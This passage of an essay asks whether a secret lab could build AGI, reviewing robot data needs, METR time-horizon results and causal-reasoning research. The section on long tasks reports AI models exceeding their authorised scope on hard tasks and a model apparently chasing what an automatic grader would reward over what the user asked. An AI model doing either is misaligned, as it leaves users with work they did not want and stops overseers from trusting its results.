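Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, focuses on a scarcer kind of data, video paired with a record of the robot's motor commands. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of remote-control robot recordings he knew of contained about one year of data and took just under a year to collect, so matching the vision-language training data at that rate would take about 100,000 years.

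That calculation assumes a single project that never grows. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day record 7.3 million hours a year, so 100 million hours would take them about 14 years, and 10,000 robots would need about 1.4 years. The same sum gives very different answers for different targets:

| Hours of robot data | 100 robots | 1,000 robots | 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.4 years | 50 days | 5 days |
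| 100 million | 137 years | 14 years | 1.4 years |
| 876 million (Goldberg's 100,000 years) | 1,200 years | 120 years | 12 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. A robot may need less data than a language model, especially if it starts from a model that has already learned what a teapot is. If each operator works 1,800 hours a year, controlling 1,000 robots remotely takes about 4,000 operators, and controlling 10,000 takes about 40,000.

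Companies are therefore looking for cheaper data, and they currently favour video from cameras that people wear while they work. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained a model on more than a million hours of this video. Nature Will (2026), another start-up, announced a model trained on a similar amount in October. Both figures are the companies' own claims. A thousand people wearing cameras for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would record two million hours, so the amounts are plausible for a company of moderate size. The people wearing the cameras would not need to know what the recordings were for.

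### Could a robot programme stay hidden?

A lab aiming at AGI in the purely cognitive sense does not need robots. If it also needs physical understanding, it can download most of the material it needs. Assran and colleagues used public video so that others could repeat their work, and released their code. Concealment becomes difficult only when the goal includes human-level physical skill, and even then the difficulty depends on who is hiding the work.

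Open X-Embodiment, a dataset from 2023, is the best evidence that robot learning needs many institutions. Researchers from 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot because no single group had enough variety. The dataset grew to more than a million recorded movements and became a standard starting point for other projects. The results for π0.7 confirm that variety helps, at least when the data has detailed labels.

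But a single company can collect varied data, and several have since gathered more than most universities could. Scale AI, which supplies training data to other companies, collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million parcels. That is more than 20 times the largest remote-control dataset he knew of, although all of it shows machines handling parcels.

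A company that wanted to hide its progress could also follow Ambi's example. Goldberg points out that industrial robots already work around the clock and that their owners save little of the data. An owner that began to save it would look no different from outside. Waymo's robot taxis likewise collect data as they carry passengers. A known company with a fleet like this would need to hide only what its models have learned from the robots, not the robots themselves.

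A small unknown lab has no such cover. It could not buy 10,000 robots or hire 40,000 operators without suppliers and job-seekers noticing. Brooks says outsiders can already guess which big companies are building humanoids by seeing where their friends get hired. But the lab can use what others have paid for. Physical Intelligence has released the weights of an earlier model, π0.5, and anyone can adapt it on a few robots in a rented flat. A good idea about learning from touch, say, could come out of such a flat, but turning it into a robot that could do most human work would still take the data.

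Simulation reduces the need for real robots more for some tasks than for others. Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk or fly. It is unreliable for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Public video is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of it on YouTube, but it doesn't include motor commands, and Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to be able to recover precise hand movements from it in the foreseeable future. V-JEPA 2 avoids this problem by not trying to recover them, but so far this has worked only for simple movements.

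Commercial pressure seems to be pushing companies to show their models to outsiders. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence and Generalist both opened waiting lists for paid access to their best models, as Google had done more than a year earlier. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* notes that the companies that make the models can learn from their customers' experience. Physical Intelligence says in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that it works with businesses in different industries partly to learn how well its models handle new tasks, machines and surroundings. A company could withhold its newest model and still learn from customers who use the previous one, but it would know less about how the new model behaves in places it doesn't control.

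Reliability takes a long time to establish. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. A secret lab can rent a few houses and test its robots there, as Physical Intelligence did with its kitchens and bedrooms. But to find out whether the robots work in nearly everyone's house, it has to send them into a great many houses, where the residents will see them.

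## Long-horizon planning and staying on course through long tasks

Most valuable work, in a house or an office, takes hundreds of steps that depend on one another. Long-horizon planning means choosing those steps with a distant goal in mind and revising them when something goes wrong. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that LLMs "certainly can't plan". If that were still true, and if fixing it required ideas from many separate groups, a closed lab would have little hope of reaching AGI alone.

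### Plans within plans

In hierarchical planning, each level of the plan sets the goals that the level below breaks into smaller steps. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The traveller first splits the trip into two sub-goals, getting to the airport and catching a plane. Getting to the airport means finding a taxi, which means going down to the street, which means standing up from the chair, and so on down to single muscle movements.

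One reason to plan this way is that the traveller can't know in advance how long the taxi will take, so he has to set off and work out the rest as he goes. Another is that the number of possible plans grows very fast with their length. Someone who chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Planning four stages of five steps separately leaves only 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000. This helps only if the stages are well chosen, because good plans for the wrong sub-goals are useless.

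In 2024 LeCun said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels of a plan for itself. He granted that an LLM could write the upper levels, as far down as words can describe them, if it had seen similar plans in training, and that most people also learn their plans from others rather than invent them. These concessions narrow his objection a good deal. Research and office work happen mostly in words, code and numbers, so an AGI in the purely cognitive sense may rarely need the muscle-by-muscle levels that LLMs lack. His objection still applies to situations unlike anything in the training data.

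LeCun also described LLMs as producing one word after another without planning the answer. A forum post from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, is evidence against this for newer models. Its test stops a model from writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT), so any planning has to happen inside the network. The post estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still has about a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person around 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

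### Why small errors add up

If a task has *n* steps that must all go right, and a system gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, it finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90% of the time. A system can therefore look nearly perfect on single steps and fail most long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports a similar pattern in AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. The agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string the steps together.

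The formula misleads because it treats the first mistake as fatal. Programmers make mistakes all day and fix them when a test fails. If a system makes a mistake in a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes, its chance of finishing is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. For a system that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, this gives:

| Mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
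|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | below 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A system that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributed much of the models' progress to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

A system can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can undo it. Unlike most faulty programs, a misread instruction produces no error message, and a system that has misunderstood the job will probably misjudge its own checks too. Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are permanent. METR's tasks are lenient in this respect, and Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself calls them "unpunishing".

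### How METR measures long tasks

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses expert estimates. One of the longer tasks, according to emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is to speed up a Python program by running it on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

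The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *P* is the model's chance of completing it, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is one half, so *H* is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

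### From minutes to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates give this series:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
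| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Anthropic) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew about 270-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release. That is a doubling every four to five months.

The individual values are much less certain than the trend. The figures up to Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and rose by more than an hour when METR enlarged the set. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so few were hard enough to distinguish the strongest models. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

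In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March, Opus 4.6's 12-hour result already made that guess look too low. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and the human completion times for many of the longest tasks are guesses.

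Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor also doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On this analysis, some of the early growth in the table was easy to achieve, and the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is more impressive.

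In November 2026 METR published a more varied set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

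### The gap between 50% and 80%

A worker who fails half the time needs constant supervision. Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR does publish 80% horizons, and Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple model of such gaps in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. With this constant hazard, as in radioactive decay, the chance of success is *P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*), where *t* is the length of the task and *H* is the 50% horizon. Success is 80% when *t* = *H* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 *H*. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the model predicts an 80% horizon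 of about 5.2 hours, two hours more than METR measured.

Mythos Preview thus failed more often on tasks of three to five hours than Ord's model predicts from its results on the longest tasks. Perhaps the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, because an agent that gets through the first few hours has understood the job and written good tests. If so, much longer projects would be more feasible than a constant risk of failure would imply.

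More likely, tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that can do some 16-hour tasks may be unable to do some three-hour ones, and this flattens the curve even if the model has become no better at staying on course. Running the model again wouldn't help with the tasks it always fails.

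The gap may also come partly from the measurement. Both horizons are points on one fitted curve, with few tasks at the long end. If the true 50% horizon is above 16 hours, the gap is larger than it looks. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon as about four hours, which would make the gap smaller.

Human testers also succeed less often on longer tasks. A commenter in the forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* says that by Claude 4.5, the models' success rate fell with task length about as gradually as people's. If so, long tasks are no longer a special weakness of AI systems, at least among tasks like METR's.

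### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and they involve no colleagues. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other fields, including driving and computer use, and found similar trends but very different time horizons.

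Naam, a technology writer, thinks the benchmark gives a badly misleading picture of what AI can do at work. He calculates from published company figures that the 80% time horizon for real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are, by his account, 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a factor of three or four, though his comparison uses extrapolated horizons instead of measured ones.

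In the underlying data, agents failed at most long research tasks but improved quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the share of real research tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run but only 35% of the time at launching one. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), they also struggled to plan experiments, and some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Agents cannot repair hidden mistakes like these.

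A long task also gives an agent more time to drift from what the user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. But the problem seems to have returned in another form with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user asked for. He thinks it pursues whatever an automatic grader would rate highly. One commentator's impression is weaker evidence than a controlled test, although the test is OpenAI's own.

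### Unfamiliar environments and computer use

LeCun doubted that LLMs could plan in situations they had never met. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to this by putting a system into small, game-like environments without instructions. The system has to act to find out what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March. The foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this Anthropic model scored 30.2% in July.

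The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores from September, each from a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The rise to 62.7% is the progress since March, and the remaining 37 points came from changing the software around the same model. Even the lower score makes it hard to maintain that LLM-based systems can't plan in new surroundings, although these surroundings are small and give quick feedback.

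Computer-use tests come closer to office work. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates ordinary software through the screen, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the models' running times in a simulation, not time horizons, which measure how long tasks take people. The scores also aren't comparable with those on ARC-AGI-3.

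### Memory and learning on the job

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that much of the difficulty lies in memory. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training. During a task, the model works from its context, the limited amount of text and images it can take in at once. When a task exceeds that limit, the harness has to save notes, shorten old material and bring back what the model needs. If the notes leave out a failed repair, the agent may try it again the next day.

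Better notes might be enough for most long projects. In that case memory is largely a software problem, and a few engineers at a company with a frontier model could solve it without a new training run.

METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours, but after a year an employee knows which parts of the code break and which manager to ask. To learn this way, a system might have to change its own parameters as it works, without losing older skills. Researchers call this continual learning, and LLMs had little of it in 2025, as GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories shows.

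The exception Kokotajlo allows in the AI Futures Project's post, an AGI that has to learn from millions of customers, also depends on continual learning. Those customers would see the unfinished AGI improve as they used it, so the company could hide its training method but not its progress.

The exception is narrower than it may seem. Like the robotics companies, an LLM company can learn from customers who use an older model, and it can also give the hidden model to its own staff. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026. That much use produces a great deal of experience with long technical tasks. Secrecy fails only if the newest system itself has to interact with a wide variety of people outside the company. That might be necessary for a system to learn how hospitals, courts and small businesses work from the inside, but there is little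 reason to expect it for mathematics or AI research.

### Who made the progress

The past three years of progress on long-term planning are hard to reconcile with the argument against a secret AGI, which treats such planning as a problem for broad, open research over many years. Every model in the time-horizon table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither company publishes its full training methods. Both built on published work, but any closed lab can do the same.

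The success is concentrated in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct results. A closed company can generate millions of checkable tasks for this training. The method is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define and may take a year to show. This slows secret projects, but open laboratories face the same difficulty and so gain little advantage.

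The public record gives less support to the idea that a single developer is secretly ahead. METR has tested models from Google, xAI and several Chinese developers as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic, and their horizons have risen too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional work. On a broader index, according to thezvi, Fable 5.2 was slightly ahead of Astra at its highest setting and level with it at the next setting down.

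However, METR's chart covers only public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October Anthropic finished training three models it had not released, and that it was using unreleased models to speed up its own AI research. The public results show that several companies' released models have stayed close in capability, but they can't rule out that one company is well ahead in private.

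Nobody has yet publicly shown a system that reliably carries a project through months of work, learns from it as an employee would, and notices when the original plan was a bad idea. Current models do parts of this, and tests that looked very hard in March 2026 were largely solved by September. A closed lab could give its agents such projects without telling anyone. Because agents usually work several times faster than people, a month of human work might take them about a week. Finding out whether the project was worth doing could take much longer, and extra chips would do little to speed that up.

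## Causal reasoning and predicting the effects of actions

A plan can fail if the planner wrongly predicts the effects of its steps. Predicting them takes causal reasoning, which the AAAI panel listed among the weaknesses of current AI systems. The argument against a secret AGI assumes that this is another problem that needs years of open work across several disciplines. But researchers have already published much of that work, and a secret lab can read it.

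### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorts causal questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a medical example of each:

- Association: what does a symptom tell us about a disease? The notation is P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among the cases where *x* occurs.
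- Intervention: if I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? The notation is P(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if someone makes *x* happen.
- Counterfactual: was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? This depends on what would have happened to the same person without the tablet.

We can't always predict the effect of an intervention from an association. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that Pearl's "do" stands for an experiment such as a randomised controlled trial. Such a trial assigns treatment at random, so the patients' condition can't influence who gets it.

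### The kidney-stone example

In a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, doctors used each treatment on 350 patients. They had these success rates:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

B looks better overall, but A did better on both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors mostly used A on large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size is a confounder, meaning it affects both which treatment a patient gets and how well the treatment works.

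To predict what would happen if every patient received the same treatment, we have to weight the two success rates by how common each size of stone is. Among all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones:

P(success | do(A)) = 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 ≈ 0.83

P(success | do(B)) = 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 ≈ 0.78

So A is better by about five percentage points, if stone size is the only confounder. The general formula, called backdoor adjustment, is P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z*), where the sum runs over all values of the confounder *z*.

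The percentages alone don't justify this calculation. Suppose the same numbers described patients with low and high blood pressure a week after treatment, and the treatments worked partly by changing blood pressure. Adjusting for blood pressure would then remove part of the effect we want to measure, and if there were no confounders, B would be the better treatment. To choose correctly, a person or a machine has to know that the size of the stone came before the treatment.

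### Why more data may not help

In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this point, called the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt (2024) summarise part of it in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Even someone who could answer every question about associations would almost always be unable to answer some questions about interventions. Exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. In the other direction, counterfactual answers determine the interventional ones, and those determine the associations, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sets out.

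Experiments don't settle every counterfactual question either. Suppose a randomised trial confirmed the success rates of 83% for A and 78% for B, and a patient for whom B had failed asked whether A would have worked. B fails 22 out of 100 patients. Perhaps A would cure everyone whom B cures and five more, in which case this patient's chance with A was about one in four. Or perhaps A would cure all 22 but fail 17 of the people whom B cures. Both possibilities are consistent with the trial's results.

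A secret lab faces the same limits as everyone else. To get past them, it needs either experiments or sound assumptions about what causes what, because training a bigger network on more of the same observations isn't enough.

### Can a language model learn causes from text?

Language models learn mostly by predicting text, so the theorem might seem to confine them to the first level. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that LLMs "cannot be causal". They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, its training text contained the relevant causal facts. For example, a model that has read many times that smoking causes cancer can correctly say that quitting lowers the risk without working anything out. On this view the model is reciting, and the models of 2023 did not do even that very well.

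But text differs from ordinary observational data because it can describe interventions and their results, as a report of a clinical trial does. A model that reads such a report receives information from the second level. Pearl accepted this in an interview with Amstat News (2023), saying that the restrictions no longer hold for systems trained on text. The LessWrong discussion *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that people's writing records what they knew, what they decided and how it turned out. A model can learn from these decisions by imitation.

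A system can also learn by acting and observing the results, as in reinforcement learning, which Pearl put at "level one and three-fourths". Wu and Yu go further in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*. They consider his original criticism of AI refuted by models such as GPT-4, though they still see value in giving AI systems a separate engine for causal inference.

Zečević and colleagues' explanation depends on text containing causal facts, so the disagreement is about causes that no text describes. A system that only repeats causal facts from text could not identify those causes, whereas one that had learned how to investigate could run an experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that systems can learn strategies for experimenting from passive data alone, especially when the data includes explanations. It also cautions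 that learning by acting can be much more effective.

### What current tests show

CLadder, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of causal reasoning. A program generates its yes-or-no questions. Each question describes some causes and effects, gives probabilities and asks, for instance, whether an action will make an outcome more likely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answers 94.7% of them correctly.

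Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that this score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length and whether the first probability was larger than the second, and it scored 86.8%. When they deleted the description of what causes what, which a proper solution requires, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

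Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder online. They also found that frontier models did no better than chance on a similar test, CounterBench. That result is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 and the far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 50%, while the random forest scored 79%. The one-word answers the test required, or some oddity in its questions, may explain part of this.

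*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a less abstract test. It has three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages, one for each of Pearl's levels. For a passage about a patient with a blocked artery, the model must say what caused the damage to his heart, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether finding the blockage earlier would have reduced the damage. GPT-5 answered 93% of the first kind correctly, 82% of the second and 72% of the third, and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well. Both models are now out of date, but accuracy fell from each level to the next in every leading model tested.

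*InterveneBench* (2026) is closer to research work because it tests whether models can design studies of real social questions. Without extra help, GPT-5.1 identified the right type of causal method for 38 of 74 studies.

### Making a model run its own experiments

The best test of the parrot argument uses variables with meaningless names, so the model can't rely on anything it has read about them. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulates populations in which some variables affect an outcome, and labels the variables with random strings. An AI agent has a budget for observing members of the population or experimenting on them, with experiments using more of it, and must then name the direct causes of the outcome. To do this properly, it has to change one variable while holding the others fixed, or it may mistake an indirect cause for a direct one.

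GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes in 100% of its puzzles. A system that could only recite causal facts could not do that, so the strong claim that LLM-based systems cannot reason about causes looks wrong. The result is still modest, because a standard statistical procedure also succeeded in 299 of 300 trials, and Astra probably solved just 15 puzzles, since the percentages in this comparison are all multiples of one fifteenth. Two other models also ran controlled experiments without being told to, as Astra did, but solved only 60% and 53% of their puzzles.

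Weaker models often failed because they didn't collect the right evidence. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from controlled experiments, it found the right causes in 14 of 15 puzzles, compared with nine when the data came from uncontrolled experiments. In another trial, a budget 125 times as large raised an agent's success rate from 17% to 78%, but the agent still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of its attempts. It mostly used the money to test more variables, and it didn't test them any better.

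Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of mistakes to designing experiments and the rest to interpreting the results. This probably overstates the difference, because they assign each mistake to the earliest step that went wrong, and a model that never tests a variable has no evidence about it to misinterpret. But *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in a similar environment, where agents often stopped investigating too early. Making them check their conclusions for consistency helped.

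Some of these weaknesses take little effort to fix. When Liu and colleagues added a five-step procedure to the instructions, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran about three or four per puzzle, and they solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the puzzles. A lab could change the instructions it gives its own models without anyone outside noticing.

### Does a general agent need a causal model?

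Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind suggest that an AI system can't be general without knowing what causes what, so a lab couldn't skip the problem.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes good decisions even after its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that copes well with a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, however its developers built or trained it. The smaller the gap between the agent's results and the best possible ones (its regret), the more accurate the model must be.

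The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. As a simplified example, suppose a doctor flags patients as high-risk when their risk of being ill exceeds 50%. We want to know what she has learned about the risk *p* for patients who take a certain drug. We tell her that a share *q* of the patients on a ward are certainly ill and that the rest have taken the drug, but not which patients are which. The overall risk is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If she starts flagging patients when *q* reaches 37.5%, the overall risk at that point must be 50%, so we can infer that *p*, the risk under this intervention, is 20%, even though she never stated it.

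The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment and know which change has occurred. Its decision also can't alter the environment that determines the result, an assumption that fits a diagnosis but not a course of treatment. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last assumption.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They show that an agent able to reach many goals of several steps each must have learned to predict what its actions will do. To extract these predictions, they offer the agent a choice between two goals and see which it pursues. The error in each extracted probability is at most

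√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

where *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a given result and *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row. The agent's chance of reaching a goal is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 24 percentage points for an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals, 7 points for 101 and 2 points for 1,001. For rare events the bound is much looser relative to *P*, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

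This theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states and rules that never change. It doesn't apply to agents whose goals extend only to the next step, because they need no such model. It covers new goals in a familiar environment, whereas the 2024 theorem covers new environments, which require more causal knowledge. Neither theorem covers an agent acting in a partly hidden world whose rules may change, as an AGI would have to.

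Even so, the theorems count against Brooks's argument that robots could do without a central model of the world. They support LeCun's view that intelligence needs a world model, but not his further claim that it needs a new kind of network. An LLM-based agent that became general enough would also have learned such a model, possibly without its developers noticing. The theorems don't show that any present system is that general.

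### What solving the problem would take

Individuals and small groups in several disciplines developed most of causal theory and published it. Jerzy Neyman, a statistician, described outcomes under different treatments in his 1923 thesis, and Donald Rubin later extended the idea to studies without randomised trials. Edward Simpson published his paper on what is now called Simpson's paradox in 1951. Judea Pearl brought in causal diagrams from computer science, and philosophers, economists and epidemiologists also contributed.

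Publishing a good idea doesn't mean other researchers will adopt it. Pearl complains that leading statisticians dismissed his diagrams as "non-scientific ad-hockery" and that many economists still avoid them. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) was still translating his three levels into the language that Rubin's followers use. A small team could get ahead by taking seriously an idea that was published in another field and ignored by its competitors.

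New theory in this area also needs very little equipment. Richens and Everitt tested their theorem on simulated environments with two hidden variables, and the 2025 paper used one with 20 states and five actions. An ordinary computer can handle either. The first paper had two authors and the second had four, and if Google DeepMind had decided not to publish them, outsiders would have had no way of knowing they existed. A large budget gives rivals little advantage in work this small. Of the three unsolved problems in the argument against a secret AGI, causal reasoning is therefore the easiest to work on in secret, at least as far as the theory goes.

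Learning what causes what in medicine or society is much harder to hide. Liu and colleagues use a standard formula in which each group in an experiment needs about 16*σ*²/*d*² members, where *σ*² is the variance of the outcome and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. For success rates near 80%, the variance is about 0.16. Detecting the five-point difference between the two kidney-stone treatments would take roughly 1,000 patients per treatment, and detecting half that difference would take 4,000. A simulation can't replace these patients, because it contains only the causes that its programmers put in or that a model has already learned. Richens and colleagues note that where an agent can't learn in advance how a domain works, it has to learn while acting, and the domain limits how fast it can learn.

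A known company could hide some of these experiments in its normal business. Online services routinely show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. An AI company could use the same method to find out which explanations people remember or which arguments change their minds, and its users would see only a chatbot. A small unknown lab has no users to experiment on, and neither can secretly test a drug on thousands of people.

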